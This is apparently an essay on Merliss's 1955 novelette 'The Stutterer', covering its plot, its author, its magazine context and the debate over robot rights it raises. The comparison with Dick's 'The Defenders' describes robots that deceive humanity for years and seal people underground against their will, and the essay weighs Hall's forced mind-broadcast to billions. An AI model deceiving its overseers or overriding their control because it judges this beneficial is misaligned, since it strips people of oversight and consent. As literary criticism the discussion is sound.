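# R. R. Merliss's "The Stutterer" (1955): robot soldiers after their war

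## The story, its author and its first printing

"The Stutterer" is a science fiction novelette of about 10,000 words by the American physician Reuben Robert Merliss, who signed it R. R. Merliss. It first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in April 1955. It is about twenty robot soldiers whom nobody wants after their war ends.

In Merliss's *The Stutterer* (1955), the robots are made of permallium, a fictional alloy that nothing known can destroy. After the war on the planet Grismet, a committee of the Galactic Senate therefore decides to chain them, set them in cement and sink them in an ocean. One robot escapes to Earth under the name Jon Hall. He breaks into a nuclear power plant, panics when the watchman raises the alarm, and soon sits down in the street of a small town to wait for his captors. On the ship taking him back, he tells Tom Jordan, the agent who hunted him, that each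 robot carries the copied mind of a human donor. Jordan unlocks his chains and leaves the way to the ship's power cable open. Hall uses the current to broadcast the robots' thoughts and sensations to thirteen billion people on Earth for fifteen minutes, then locks himself back in his cell.

On Grismet, Jordan waits for his chief to fire him, but the chief hands him a message. The committee has voted 17–0 to rescind its order, free the robots from their cement and give them "reasonable and humane treatment" until it makes a permanent decision about them. Jordan keeps his job, and the two men have a drink.

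### The setting and the war

The story is set in the early twenty-third century; the committee's order is dated January 18, 2214. By then humans have conquered (Merliss's verb) eight thousand planets, hundreds of light-years apart. Ships travel between them by "pulse drive", repeatedly moving above and below the speed of light, and the trip from Earth to Grismet takes eighteen hours.

Other intelligent species belong to this civilization too. The inspector at the rocket port tells Hall that as a human he can skip immigration, so presumably some travelers cannot. The Galactic Senate has nonhuman members, and one of them, Prantal Aminopterin, the delegate from "Casseiopeia", chairs the Peace Committee, which condemned the robots. He is small and furry, much like a large squirrel, and has a weakness for salted almonds. His name looks like a physician's private joke, since aminopterin was also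 a drug that doctors had begun giving to children with leukemia in the late 1940s.

Earth is recognizably the America of 1955 with better machinery. The Sacramento River now runs south through a bed of concrete and steel and waters orchards in the Mojave. Families park copters on their roofs and watch the "teledepth", which serves as both television and videophone. Atomic power is so common that people run small illegal piles to avoid the tax on it. But a county sheriff with hay fever still keeps the peace, and a space pilot still plays pinochle for dollars. In Montana, Jordan's instruments pick up strong radiation from bare ground where, the local authorities explain, an atomic plant blew up in the Third World War.

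Merliss calls the fighting on Grismet "the first national war in centuries". It was fought between nations on a single planet, not between star systems. Volunteers came from other worlds, "the uncivilized few" who had read about battles in their history books and found the old stories exciting. When the story opens, they are crowding the ticket windows to go home, and on the ship they play cards and chatter.

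Merliss says almost nothing else about the war. He doesn't name either side, give the cause or say who won. Hall mentions that a country made the robots and needed their loyalty. Jordan's chief adds that the men who could explain how the robots work are dead or in hiding. This might suggest that the robots' side lost, but that is only a guess.

Merliss's opinion of the war is plainer. The customs inspector speaks of "so-called adventurers", and the chief, who has to deal with the aftermath, wonders aloud when the human race will grow up. All the scorn is for people who crossed the galaxy to fight because it sounded like fun. In the opening scene, a silent passenger sits among them, looking out at the stars. He had no say in becoming a soldier, and he is the one treated worst under the law.

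### Hall, Jordan and Macrae

The name on the fugitive's papers is Jon Hall, the only name Merliss gives him. He is about six feet tall and passes for human at a glance. He calculates that he weighs some four thousand pounds, so the early suspense comes from chairs, ramps and soft ground. The inspector finds him too quiet for a veteran and would have guessed "a doctor or maybe a writer". Merliss was both. Hall stutters when he talks to people, but not in his silent exchanges with the other robots. The stutter also disappears when he loses his temper, as when he calls a townsman's rumor a lie.

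Merliss doesn't use the word "robot" until well past the middle of the story, when Jordan visits the prisoner in his cell on the ship. Before that, the narration calls Hall "the fugitive", "the traveler" or simply "Hall", while the people looking for him talk of a "machine" or a "thing". By the time the word appears, the reader has spent most of the story following Hall's worries, so it does little to change their impression of him.

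Tom Jordan is twenty-six, lean, dark and keen, and this is his first assignment. Beginners normally work beside an older agent, but Jordan works alone because the agency has eight thousand planets to search and too few people. His chief sends him to Earth because it seems the least likely hiding place, and tells him so. Jordan follows the rules closely. Near Eugene, Oregon, he finds an atomic pile in the backyard of a metal die company, turns down the owner's bribe and files charges for the bribe as well as the tax. Merliss gives him no rebellious streak, so it is hard for him when he later leaves a cell door unlatched.

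The chief is not named until the last scene, when the committee addresses a message to Captain Lawrence Macrae of the Detection Agency, Grismet. He smokes a pipe filled with imported Earth tobacco and keeps some of his doubts to himself. He briefs Jordan in person, which flatters the young man, but he does it partly to talk the matter through for himself. When he feels low, he switches on a wall map of the galaxy and looks at the conquered planets until he is proud of humanity again.

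Most of the minor characters are ordinary people who come across Hall by accident. A red-headed boy called Jimmy, out picking raspberries, sees him sink into hard ground. Eddie Yudovich, an arthritic watchman at a power plant that doesn't need one, hits him on the head with a wrench. Sheriff Berkhammer calls out the state's troops and worries about looking foolish. Merliss moves freely between their points of view, and none of them is a villain. The danger to Hall on Earth comes from rumor and fear among people who would ordinarily be decent enough.

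### Reuben Merliss

Merliss came from Brooklyn. He was born on March 20, 1915 and died on June 20, 1987, according to both Author Wars' *R. R. Merliss*, a science fiction bibliography, and *Reuben Merliss*, a page on the book-cataloging site LibraryThing. He had just turned forty when the April 1955 *Astounding* came out. The only science fiction Author Wars lists for him is this story and its translations, so he appears to have published no other, at least under his own name.

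Ten years later he turned to novels about doctors. Doubleday in New York and Robert Hale in Britain published *The Year of the Death* in 1965. An Australian bookseller on Biblio lists it at 351 pages and describes a young doctor at the time of the Great Plague, which to an English reader usually means London in 1665. A second dealer on Biblio calls it Merliss's first novel and says it is set in 1348, during the Black Death, with a physician struggling to learn more about a disease that people expect to kill everyone.

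AbeBooks lists the second, *Consider the Season*, with the subtitle *A Novel of the Making of a Doctor*. A reader's summary on LibraryThing describes a medical student, Dan McDermott, who comes to Los Angeles after his mother's suicide to look for his absent father and works as a pharmacist through four years of medical school. One softcover copy has a more sensational pitch, about "a brilliant, ambitious young doctor and his women".

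Sources give different dates for both books. LibraryThing has 1968 for the plague novel and 1969 for *Consider the Season*. Listings from booksellers with copies to sell are more reliable, and they date the first editions to 1965 and 1968. Nearly all the dated copies of *Consider the Season* on Biblio are from Doubleday in 1968, and one dealer transcribes a Library of Congress number beginning with 68, which is consistent with that date. The 1969 date belongs to Hale's British edition.

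He seems to have published as a physician too. An R. R. Merliss wrote "Phenol Marasmus", a two-page 1972 paper in the *Journal of Occupational Medicine* on wasting associated with phenol, an industrial chemical. The initials, the uncommon surname and the profession match.

Knowing that a doctor wrote "The Stutterer" changes how parts of it read. A stutter is a symptom that makes no sense in a machine, and Macrae, who knows that one of the robots has it, cannot explain it. Nobody gets any further until Jordan sits down on the floor of the cell and asks the robot, as a doctor would ask a patient. The story is not really a medical one, since no doctor appears in it and nobody is ill. But like Jordan, the hero of the plague novel wants to understand something that terrifies everyone around him, and Merliss had evidently been interested in that situation for a decade.

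### *Astounding* in 1955

John W. Campbell, Jr. edited the magazine that bought the story. Amazing Stories' *Retro Magazine Review*, which looks back at the July 1955 issue, calls it the central magazine of science fiction's "Golden Age", from 1938 through the 1940s. Campbell demanded better prose than that of the 1930s pulp magazines, pressed his writers for plausible scientific reasons behind their inventions, and gave newcomers a great deal of support. The reviewer also faults him for tolerating imperialist and sometimes racist attitudes and for his taste for crank science. Campbell published L. Ron Hubbard's first essay on Dianetics, the forerunner of Scientology.

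By 1955 *Astounding* had serious rivals. *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* had started in 1949 and *Galaxy* in 1950, and according to Amazing Stories, the field was broader and better written than in the 1940s. The reviewer considers the July issue mediocre and the start of a long decline.

"The Stutterer" suits Campbell's preferences in some respects. Merliss was a newcomer, and he gave telepathy a mechanism. The robots' thoughts travel as electromagnetic waves, and reaching human minds takes a very large supply of current. Hall therefore spends the story trying to get to a power cable, so the plot depends on this mechanism.

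The story's politics are harder to place. Three months later Campbell ran "In Clouds of Glory" by Algis Budrys, in which a secret agency from Earth stirs up wars among alien peoples so that humans can conquer them afterwards. Amazing Stories calls it "profoundly offensive". In Merliss's story, the people who enjoy war are an embarrassment, and a squirrel-like alien signs the order that puts things right. Yet Macrae's remedy for low spirits is to look at a map of conquered planets, and nothing suggests that Merliss meant readers to disapprove. The reviewer says that Campbell, though right-wing, would print writers who disagreed with him. Merliss may be a mild example, or he may have shared some of the magazine's assumptions and not others.

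### The April issue

Street & Smith published the April issue, volume 55, number 2, as a 35-cent digest, according to Author Wars' *Astounding Science Fiction, April 1955*. Kelly Freas painted the cover for Poul Anderson's "The Long Way Home", a four-part serial that began in that issue. In it, a crew tests a new space drive and returns to find that five thousand years have passed on Earth.

Menrva Books' *Astounding Science Fiction, April 1955* lists the rest of the issue's contents. The other novelette was Everett B. Cole's "The Players", and Lee Correy contributed a short story, "The Plains of Saint Augustine". Campbell's editorial was "Point of Diminishing Returns". The regular departments included P. Schuyler Miller's book reviews and the letter column, "Brass Tacks". Merliss's illustrator, Riley, illustrated five stories for the magazine in 1954 and 1955, which is all Amazing Stories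 could discover about him or her.

Readers sent a great many letters about Donald Kingsbury's article "The Right to Breed", apparently almost all of them hostile. According to a recollection in Amazing Stories, Kingsbury argued that the state should prevent overpopulation by letting only "worthy" parents have children. Campbell replied in July with an editorial, "The Fanatic". He said the article was meant to show that a writer can connect facts with logical-looking steps and reach an awful conclusion, and that readers were supposed to notice. Kingsbury later confirmed this and said Campbell had made him revise the piece several times to get it right. Two of the three letters Campbell printed in July had missed the point.

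There is no sign that Campbell meant the article and "The Stutterer" as a pair. They are similar, though, because the Peace Committee in Merliss's story also moves by sensible-looking steps, from having a weapon nobody can destroy to burying it alive.

The magazine printed a short teaser above the story. Editors commonly wrote such lines themselves, so this one may well be Campbell's. It begins with the idea that a toy gun can kill a man if he dies of fright, and ends with the question of what deadly thing must lie "forever locked in buried concrete—a thing or an idea?" The comparison is cleverer than most teasers, because a toy gun is dangerous only through what its victim believes, and Macrae tells Jordan that no robot has yet injured any of the people hunting them. But it fits only partly, because people also have a real reason to fear Hall, who can crumple the barrel of a shotgun in one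 hand.

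## Why the robot soldiers are feared and sentenced to burial

### What the robots can do

Macrae describes the robots to Jordan before sending him to Earth. He says a hundred atom blasts in a row might take a micron off a lump of permallium, which also withstands any heat or pressure that people can produce. Each robot also has an inaccessible built-in power source, so nobody can switch it off or wait for it to run down. The designers did this deliberately for a war.

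The robots are enormously strong, and Macrae warns Jordan that one could crush him to death with two fingers. But each weighs two tons, which is mostly a handicap on Earth. Hall has to keep to pavement because he would sink to his hips in an open field, where any child could outrun him.

The robots can communicate with one another across space. Sitting on a hillside in California, Hall closes his eyes and talks to the other nineteen on Grismet, and when he opens them again the captives see what he sees. Macrae knows that the robots communicate but has no idea how. He is more puzzled by their loyalty, and asks Jordan whether it isn't surprising that they protect one another and try to keep one another from being caught. An army would value both traits, but after the war they mean that a robot on the run still has the support of the others.

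The robots' one disadvantage in hiding is that their thinking gives off radiation. A meter can detect it from two thousand miles away and locate the source from within fifty. By the time Hall lands on Earth, the hunters have caught seventeen of the twenty. One of the two still free on Grismet is in an ice cave near the pole, where the hunters have just detected him. The other is hiding in a warehouse cellar in the main city and has scattered radioactive decoys around it to gain time. Hall's chances are better because Earth is full of illegal atomic piles, which interfere with the meters.

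### The disposal order

The Peace Committee therefore had twenty weapons that it couldn't melt, crush, blow up or turn off. It could catch them, since nets and chains made of permallium will hold a permallium robot, but the robots would never grow old, so someone would have to guard them forever. Merliss doesn't give the committee's reasoning, but the committee presumably chose to bury them in cement on the ocean floor because they would need no guards there.

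The disposal order calls for chains that are also made of permallium. They must be the main restraint, since cement alone would hardly hold someone who can cave in a cannon with his fist. One robot hangs upside down in his block under six miles of water, with the stone pressing on his eyes, ears and chest. Blue mud drifts down and will slowly harden around the block, and he is to stay there, blind and unable to move, for millions of years.

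He will apparently be awake for all of it. Merliss never shows a robot sleeping, and the robots buried in cement can still think and reach Hall. This is why the seventeen captives are so greedy for the view through Hall's eyes. They look at blue sky and orchards, knowing they may have only hours of sight left.

The committee calls the burial "disposal", as if the robots were surplus equipment. No official accuses them of a crime. Burial is the only way to be rid of them for good, and because they can't die, it is a worse sentence than execution.

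People could be kept safe from the robots without burying them. For the trip back to Grismet, workers hastily line one room of a ship with permallium, and the room holds Hall until Jordan chooses to leave the door unlatched. When the committee changes its mind, it tells Macrae to put the robots in "some safe place". The committee could have found or built such a place in January, but keeping the robots there would have taken money and attention for a very long time, and the committee preferred a solution that let everyone forget about them.

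### Macrae's interview with Jordan

Macrae has to enforce the order, and he plainly dislikes it. He admits his agency doesn't know everything about the robots and suspects there are "still a few secret angles". He can't reach the builders to ask them. But he knows his people have caught most of the twenty robots and that none has hurt them.

Macrae has trouble choosing words for the robots. When he remarks on their loyalty, Jordan objects that they are only machines. Macrae closes his eyes for a moment, looking tired, and repeats the phrase. Soon afterwards, as he starts to explain how to track them, he says "their brain", stops to consider the word and changes it to "thinking apparatus". He also switches pronouns, telling Jordan to keep away from "the thing you are hunting" and then calling it "he" a moment later.

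At the end Macrae asks Jordan what he thinks of the sentence. Jordan supposes that it's the only thing to do, since "it's not as though they were human". The argument depends almost entirely on that second reason, because nobody would seal a human prisoner in cement for a million years, however dangerous or awkward to guard he was. Macrae says he guesses so. Then, when Jordan is halfway out of the door, Macrae asks whether he knew that one of the robots stutters.

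Macrae doesn't say why he brings up the one thing he knows about the robots that fits badly with Jordan's answer. He may want to see whether the young man notices. Jordan is puzzled and leaves. Macrae has thought about this longer than Jordan has, but that makes no practical difference, and nineteen robots are in cement before the story ends.

### The alarm in California

Hall's first conversation on the road in California goes well. Jimmy, the boy with the raspberries, offers him some, notices his stutter and mentions a classmate who has one too. He also tells Hall that the two nearest power plants are at Red Mountain and Ballarat. Then a sports car rushes past. Hall steps off the pavement to avoid touching the boy, and his leg sinks into the ground to mid-calf.

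Jimmy stamps on the earth beside the hole and finds it hard as rock. He has heard about the robots on the teledepth, and he screams and fights to get away. Hall lets go of his jacket when he promises to listen, but the boy runs anyway. He stops when Hall shouts that he couldn't follow Jimmy because he would sink. Chewing a blade of grass a hundred feet away, Jimmy realizes that Hall could have hurt him badly and didn't. He keeps quiet for about four hours.

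Jimmy is the only person in these scenes who changes his mind about Hall by looking at what Hall has done. His father scolds him for it, saying the boy has more loyalty to "a lousy machine" than to the human race. Even Jimmy exaggerates a little when he tells Jordan about the footprint, saying that Hall sank to the knee.

Jordan believes him, partly because of the stutter, and flies south. On the way he begins to fear that the robot means to tear open the atomic pile at the power plant and set off the hafnium inside. He calls Sheriff Berkhammer and demands a national alarm. The sheriff objects that anyone who came within a hundred yards of the pile would burn up, and asks why the robot would want to blow himself to pieces. Jordan shouts back that the robot is made of permallium. The sheriff turns pale and calls Sacramento.

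That reply shows that Hall could survive the explosion, but not why he would want one, and neither man returns to the question. By half past seven, a mechanized battalion with tanks and artillery is guarding the plant at Red Mountain, and Jordan is telling the sheriff he would rather see him fired than "vaporized along with fifty million other people".

Hall is at the other plant, Ballarat, where the watchman Eddie Yudovich finds him kneeling over a hole in the floor with the main power cable in his hands, glowing blue. Yudovich knows that nobody can touch that cable and live, but he assumes someone is stealing electricity. He shouts and throws the alarm switch, which turns on a hundred arc lights and a siren. Hall drops the wires and runs, although he is indestructible and Yudovich is an old man with bad knees. Yudovich, who was a pitcher in his youth, throws a wrench that bounces off Hall's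 head with a clang. He hasn't connected the intruder with the robot on the news, which is probably why he is so brave.

The other robots are furious with Hall for running. They advise him to hide in town, where the pile will mask his radiation. Every teledepth there is broadcasting bulletins about him, and people have come out into the main street. A farmhand named Randy tells a friend that the thing from Grismet has just killed a child.

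The rumor of a murdered child is false. Merliss doesn't trace it to its source, but it probably grew out of Jimmy's meeting with Hall through several retellings. Randy heard it from his brother-in-law, who heard it from somebody in the state guard. When Hall calls it a lie, Randy explains that the teledepth hasn't reported the murder because the authorities don't want to scare people, which lets him treat the lack of any evidence as support for the rumor.

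Hall walks away in a rage, and the sidewalk breaks under him. He grabs a palm tree, which snaps, and he falls into a parked car and crushes its front. Randy screams that it's him. A man steps out of a store and fires both barrels of a shotgun into Hall's chest, which burns a hole in his shirt. Someone else fires a rifle at him. At the end of the street, several men drag out a small howitzer, probably the only one in the local armory, but they can't lower the muzzle enough to aim, and they run when he comes close.

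After crumpling the shotgun, Hall tears the howitzer off its carriage and caves it in with one blow, calling the townspeople fools. Then his anger fades. He sits down on the twisted barrel with his head in his hands and waits for the ships with the nets.

### Whether the fear is justified

The damage from Hall's day on Earth comes to a hole in a floor, some cracked paving, a palm tree, a car and two guns. He hurts nobody, although people hit him, shoot at him and spread lies about him. Most importantly, he knows what is waiting for him on Grismet, so he has very little left to lose and threats can't do much to restrain him.

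The other robots' record is good too, though harder to judge. The hunters use nets and net bombs, which they can presumably throw from a safe distance, so some of the robots may never have had the chance to hurt them. Macrae's assurance to Jordan also covers only the hunt. Merliss never says what the robots did in the war. They were soldiers, and Hall tells the customs inspector that he was in the fighting, so it would be odd if none of the twenty had killed anyone. Someone from Grismet who had faced them in battle might have good reason to fear them, but no such person appears in the story.

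Jordan's alarm was reasonable. He knew that Hall, a robot who could survive a nuclear explosion, was walking toward a nuclear plant and had every reason to hate the people hunting him. Earlier that day, Jordan had landed at the site of the old explosion in Montana. He could not have guessed that Hall only wanted the electricity to send a message. Calling out a battalion for nothing would embarrass a sheriff, but Jordan thought ignoring a real threat could kill fifty million people.

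Jordan does have one piece of evidence that Hall is not ready to kill fifty million people. Hall had a witness, a boy, by the jacket on an empty road and let him go with a polite request to wait a few hours. Someone prepared to kill so many would hardly have risked his plan to spare one boy. Jordan sees that this needs explaining, but he doesn't ask about it until Hall is in chains.

The robots could also cause accidents. A two-ton man who trips on a bad stretch of sidewalk can kill a bystander, and if anyone had been sitting in that parked car, Randy's rumor might have come true in substance. Hall has a temper too, and although he takes it out on the howitzer, a crowd could hardly count on that. People would have good reason to keep such robots off ordinary streets, at least until they knew them better, but not to bury them alive. The townspeople who shoot at Hall do so because they believe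 he murders children, not because of the risk of accidents.

### "First to Serve" and "The Defenders"

Eleven months earlier, *Astounding* had printed another story in which the authorities sink a robot soldier in concrete. Algis Budrys's "First to Serve" (May 1954) is mostly the diary of Pimmy (Prototype Mechanical Man I), a robot that the engineers Heywood and Russell build for the American armed forces in 1974. The services all want robot soldiers but can't agree on what kind. So Heywood gives Pimmy every ability and installs cutoffs, which let Heywood test each service's version by switching off parts of Pimmy.

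Each reduced version of Pimmy fails. With his individuality switched off, he only follows orders, and he is so slow that an enemy would stop him within thirty seconds of combat. If he keeps his individuality but loses his will, he carries out an order intelligently and then has nothing to do. Russell imagines sending such a robot on patrol. It comes back to find its officer gone or the war over, and sits there until a technician arrives to change its tapes. An officer could try to write orders for every case, but no one could fight a war that way. The only good soldier is the complete Pimmy, who can judge a new situation for himself. But he is also tougher than the people who would command him and learns almost instantly, so they don't want him.

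Hall says his makers gave the robots human minds because they needed loyal soldiers. Budrys argues that a robot has to think for itself to be any use in battle. If Budrys is right, even a more careful designer couldn't have built Merliss's robots without the independence that worries people after the war.

The fear in "First to Serve" is mainly about who will be in charge. Ligget, a spy posing as a technician, asks what would happen if the robots decided they were fitter than people to run the world, and Heywood answers that they are. Schlock Value's blog review, *“First to Serve” by Algis Budrys* (2018), reads it as a story about officers who would never give up authority to anything, least of all something better at war. Nobody in "The Stutterer" worries about this. Twenty robots could hardly take over eight thousand planets, and people fear instead that Hall will kill them.

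Pimmy kills Ligget, who comes to the laboratory drunk one night to taunt him. The director later writes that the robot killed Ligget while wrecking the place, apparently by accident, and has no memory of it. Schlock Value assumes that Ligget attacked the laboratory and Pimmy defended it. That is possible, but the director blames the robot for the damage. Either way, the military can cite a death, while no one mentions any that Merliss's committee could cite.

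The engineers take down the last of Pimmy's diary through a hole in the concrete. In it, he asks someone to say goodbye to Heywood and Russell for him. Then they fill the hole and ship the block to the Patuxent River. The story ends with a notice to boats that the block is dangerous only at extreme low tide. Merliss may well have read this story before he wrote his own. Budrys's director is also called Hall, though the name is common enough for that to be a coincidence.

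In Philip K. Dick's *The Defenders* (*Galaxy*, January 1953), the robots shut the humans away. Americans and Russians have lived deep underground for eight years, making weapons for robots called leadys, which are supposed to be fighting for them on the surface. The leadys stopped the war as soon as the people had gone below, but they still report that it continues and that the surface is radioactive. They had looked for the war's purpose and found none, except perhaps as an outlet for human hatred, and they decided to keep up the pretense until the hatred wore out. They build models of ruined cities, photograph them and send the pictures down as news, though the real San Francisco is in perfect repair.

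The leadys' makers built them so that they can't harm people. When an American party comes up to investigate, its frightened soldiers destroy leady after leady, and none shoots back. By the standard of the crowd in Ballarat, these robots are as safe as robots could be. Yet they have deceived the human race for eight years, and they have bombs in place to seal the tunnels if anyone tries to restart the war. Dick clearly thinks they are right, and the people below will get out within months, but nobody consulted them.

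The American commander, Franks, is sure that the leadys won't stop his men from going back down to organize a takeover. "They're only machines," he says, much as Jordan does about the robots of Grismet, but when he turns around, the tunnel is gone.

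## How the robots win a hearing, and what their claim rests on

### The talk in the cell

The ship carrying Hall has to circle Earth until it is cleared to leave for Grismet. Pulse drive makes a ship so massive that two ships passing within a hundred thousand miles could wreck each other, so technicians on the ground must plot every trip. Jordan plays pinochle during the wait with the pilot, a veteran named Wilkins, and loses seventy-six dollars because he can't keep his mind on the cards. In the middle of a hand he gets up, walks past his own cabin and goes into the cell.

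Hall lies on the floor with permallium shackles on his arms and legs. Jordan is embarrassed and can hardly look at him. Nobody has told Jordan to question the prisoner, but he says he doesn't understand what Hall did on Earth and would feel better if Hall explained it.

Jordan first asks why Hall let Jimmy, the boy on the road, go, since without Jimmy nobody would have known which planet to search. Hall asks whether Jordan would kill a child. Jordan, a little annoyed, says of course not, but that he isn't a robot. He then asks about the old watchman at Ballarat, who couldn't have stopped Hall from doing anything. Hall says the siren and the lights rattled him and he panicked. Still puzzled, Jordan asks why Hall stutters.

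The answer explains all three things. Hall's makers wanted soldiers who would be loyal to their country, and as Hall puts it, "only living things are loyal". The robots therefore had to think like human beings, so the makers magnetically copied the mind of a human donor onto a strip of permallium in each robot's head. Hall's donor stuttered, lost his nerve when things got rough and couldn't have killed a child, whatever was at stake.

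Hall calls this the robots' "one Achilles heel". He is the only robot known to stutter, so he must mean the human mind, not the stutter. The makers wanted one human trait, loyalty, but had to accept the rest of the human personality too. They may not even have got the loyalty they wanted, since Merliss shows the robots caring about one another but never about the country that built them.

Hall's stutter is better evidence for his account than anything he says. An engineer designing a mind from nothing would hardly give it a stutter, but someone copying a whole man might be unable to leave it out. The stutter also comes and goes, as a person's might, and it clears up when Hall loses his temper, which a fault in a voice mechanism presumably would not do. Jordan had heard about it from both Macrae and Jimmy before Hall had any reason to ask him for sympathy. Jordan never considers that a prisoner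 facing burial might well invent a human past, but Hall's story fits what Jordan already knew.

Jordan feels physically ill. He had told Macrae that burial was acceptable because the robots weren't human, and now he believes that Hall is human and immortal. At the door he asks what Hall wanted with the power plants. The answer, which Merliss withholds for another page, makes Jordan feel even worse, probably because he had called out a battalion to stop a man from asking for help.

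### Jordan leaves the door open

Jordan lies on his bunk, smokes a cigarette and paces the corridor. On about his tenth pass he goes back into the cell and unlocks the shackles, saying he doesn't think Hall is very dangerous. He then mentions casually that the ship runs on an atomic pile and that a trap door in the control room leads to the cables. He adds that they will probably leave Earth's atmosphere in about fifteen minutes, and that he thinks he'll go play cards with the pilot.

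He never tells Hall to do anything, perhaps because he can't bring himself to say it aloud. He doesn't seem to be protecting himself, since he later admits everything to Macrae at once.

Wilkins, the pilot, is reading a magazine and doesn't want another game. Jordan snatches it away and insists that they play in his own cabin, well away from the controls. Wilkins thinks this is about the seventy-six dollars. He doesn't know that a two-ton robot, strong enough to kill both men and take the ship, is loose in the corridor.

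### The broadcast

Hall creeps to the control room and finds copper wire in a locker. The other robots had fallen silent with despair when the hunters caught him. Now they crowd back into his mind, and he learns to his horror that all nineteen are in cement.

The robots talk by waves, which current from the cable makes strong enough to pass through the hull and spread over the northwest quarter of Earth, from Hawaii to Labrador and from Baffin Land to Omaha. The waves produce the same thoughts and pictures in the brains of the thirteen billion people there as in Hall's.

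All nineteen clamor to speak, but Hall goes first. He tells of the war, the robots and the cement, and says the robots only want to live in peace. His audience presumably never hears the stutter, because he speaks mind to mind. Then he lets the others through, and they send memories and sensations as well as words. A man flying a copter cab from Manhattan to Oyster Bay suddenly feels that he is the robot who hangs upside down in his cement block. When it is over, the man's throat is so dry that he can hardly talk, and his passenger is pale and trembling.

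A butcher in San Rafael listens, frozen with horror, but soon recovers and remarks that this sure beats the teledepth as a way of sending messages. His customer, a housewife, is furious with him. She calls the people on Grismet barbarians, hesitates over what to call their victims and settles on "people". She asks why nobody said "that they were human", then walks out determined to do something, though she doesn't know what.

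After fifteen minutes Hall disconnects the wire, closes the trap door and locks himself back in his cell. Although he could have tried to seize the ship, he stays a prisoner on the way to his own block of cement and relies on strangers to change their minds before he gets there.

### The argument for the robots

The argument that persuades Jordan and the housewife goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to bury an innocent human being alive forever.
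2. Anyone with a human mind counts as a human being for this purpose, whatever his body consists of.
3. Each permallium robot has a human mind.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to bury the robots alive forever.

Even when defending the disposal order, Jordan assumed that nobody should treat a human being this way. In the story, the robots' minds are copied from human ones. The doubtful step is that having a human mind is enough to entitle a robot to the same protection. Merliss treats this as obvious, and Jordan is convinced almost as soon as he hears about the strip.

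In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza argue for that step. They start from the principle that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They hold that only psychological and social differences are relevant, so a body matters only through its effects on how someone thinks, feels and relates to others.

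They also ask the reader to imagine surgeons replacing a small part of a person's brain with an artificial part that contributes exactly the same to her psychology. Surely she would keep her rights. If the surgeons continued until nothing natural remained, the result would be a wholly artificial being with the same rights.

The woman in this example stays one person throughout, but Hall's donor presumably got up after the copying and went on with his life, which would make Hall a second person who started out with the donor's character. This would matter if Hall wanted the donor's house or bank account. It doesn't affect whether a committee may set him in cement, because somebody would suffer either way.

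Schwitzgebel and Garza partly accept that losing one copy of a mind might be less serious if the mind can be copied again. If a being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, that seems less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique. But a spare copy of Hall's mind would not help the Hall at the bottom of the ocean. Schwitzgebel and Garza also suggest that it may be worse to destroy a being with a thousand years left than a natural twin with ten, and the robots have millions of years ahead of them.

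A skeptic could also say that a recording of a man's mind has no feelings. The broadcast, which appears to let thirteen billion people feel what the robots feel, is evidence against this but not proof, because those people feel what a signal produces in their own brains. A film can frighten an audience without feeling fear. Still, the cab driver has more evidence of the robots' feelings than he has ever had of his passenger's, and he doesn't doubt that his passenger has feelings.

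In *Robots*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar whose psychology has the same organization as a human being's. He argued that once people know all about Oscar's body and psychology, the question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". They have to decide whether to treat him as a fellow member of their linguistic community. Putnam preferred to include robots like Oscar, because discriminating between hard and soft bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin color.

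A commentator at the same symposium replied that Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote", but granted that people who met such a robot might "helplessly" accept it, whatever accepting it amounted to. Something like this happens to the housewife in the butcher's shop in Merliss's story. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, counts Putnam's paper, which came nine years after the story, among the earliest academic work on what people might owe to artificial beings.

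### A robot without a donor

The housewife is angry because nobody told her the robots were human. Her complaint wouldn't help a robot whose mind had been built from scratch, even if it dreaded the dark and the pressure of the stone as much as Hall does. Jordan's reasoning wouldn't help it either, and Hall might not speak up for it, since he thinks machines can't be loyal.

Putnam discusses a related argument by the philosopher Paul Ziff. If something grows in a garden like a flower but turns out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, people call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that structure decides whether a thing is alive, and that a thing must be alive to be conscious. Putnam replied that people naturally go by structure with plants, which don't exhibit much behavior, but that the way behavior is organized should count for much more when something acts like a person.

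Ziff's test would also exclude Hall, since he is entirely metal. A reader who accepts Hall must be judging him by how he thinks and feels, and on that basis it is hard to exclude a robot that thinks and feels the same way but never had a donor. Schwitzgebel and Garza would accept both, and they add that people would probably owe more to beings they had created than to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children. On that view, the country that built the robots has a special duty to them, though nobody in the story mentions one.

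This civilization also has less excuse than most for thinking that only humans matter. The chairman of the Peace Committee looks like a squirrel, and presumably nobody would propose sinking him in the ocean because he isn't human. It would be more defensible to argue that living creatures have claims that machines don't, but Jordan and the housewife talk about being human instead.

The chairman's own reasons are better. He already knew about the war, the robots and the cement. From the broadcast he learns that the robots would commit no crime that other sane humans wouldn't, that they want to live in peace and, "most of all", that their sentence horrifies them. That horror would be a reason to spare any robot who could feel it, with or without a donor. Merliss doesn't develop this argument, and he may not have noticed that it is better than the hero's.

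The assurance about crime is weaker than it sounds, because sane human beings commit murder. Hall spared Jimmy because of the character he got from his donor. Since only one robot is known to stutter, the makers probably used other donors, and Merliss says nothing about their characters. An army might well choose people who could kill. A robot with a brutal donor would have as good a claim to be human as Hall, but he would be a brutal and indestructible man, which would be a strong reason to guard him carefully, as governments guard dangerous people.

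### Was the broadcast fair?

People received the broadcast without agreeing to it and couldn't shut it out. It was also dangerous, because the cab driver was in the air when he lost all sense of his own body, and the heaviest traffic in this world is copters flying in lanes half a mile up. Merliss mentions no crashes, but among thirteen billion people there would surely have been some. Hall couldn't harm one boy to save himself, yet he may have killed many people with the broadcast without knowing it.

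No one could answer him, either. The broadcast didn't reach Grismet, where people who had fought against the robots might have had something to add. The sensations prove that burial is terrible, but not that it is undeserved, since a murderer in the same block would feel the same stone against his eyes.

In Hall's defense, he had no better way to get a hearing. Nothing suggests that the committee listened to the robots before it condemned them, and the public knew them mainly from alarming bulletins. When Hall tried ordinary speech in Ballarat, a man shot him in the chest. The broadcast also left people free to make up their own minds afterwards, as the butcher did, and Hall made no threats. This is a good defense of appealing to the public, but a weaker defense of taking over people's senses. He could have sent the words without the sensations, though the words alone might not have worked.

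### Jordan's disobedience

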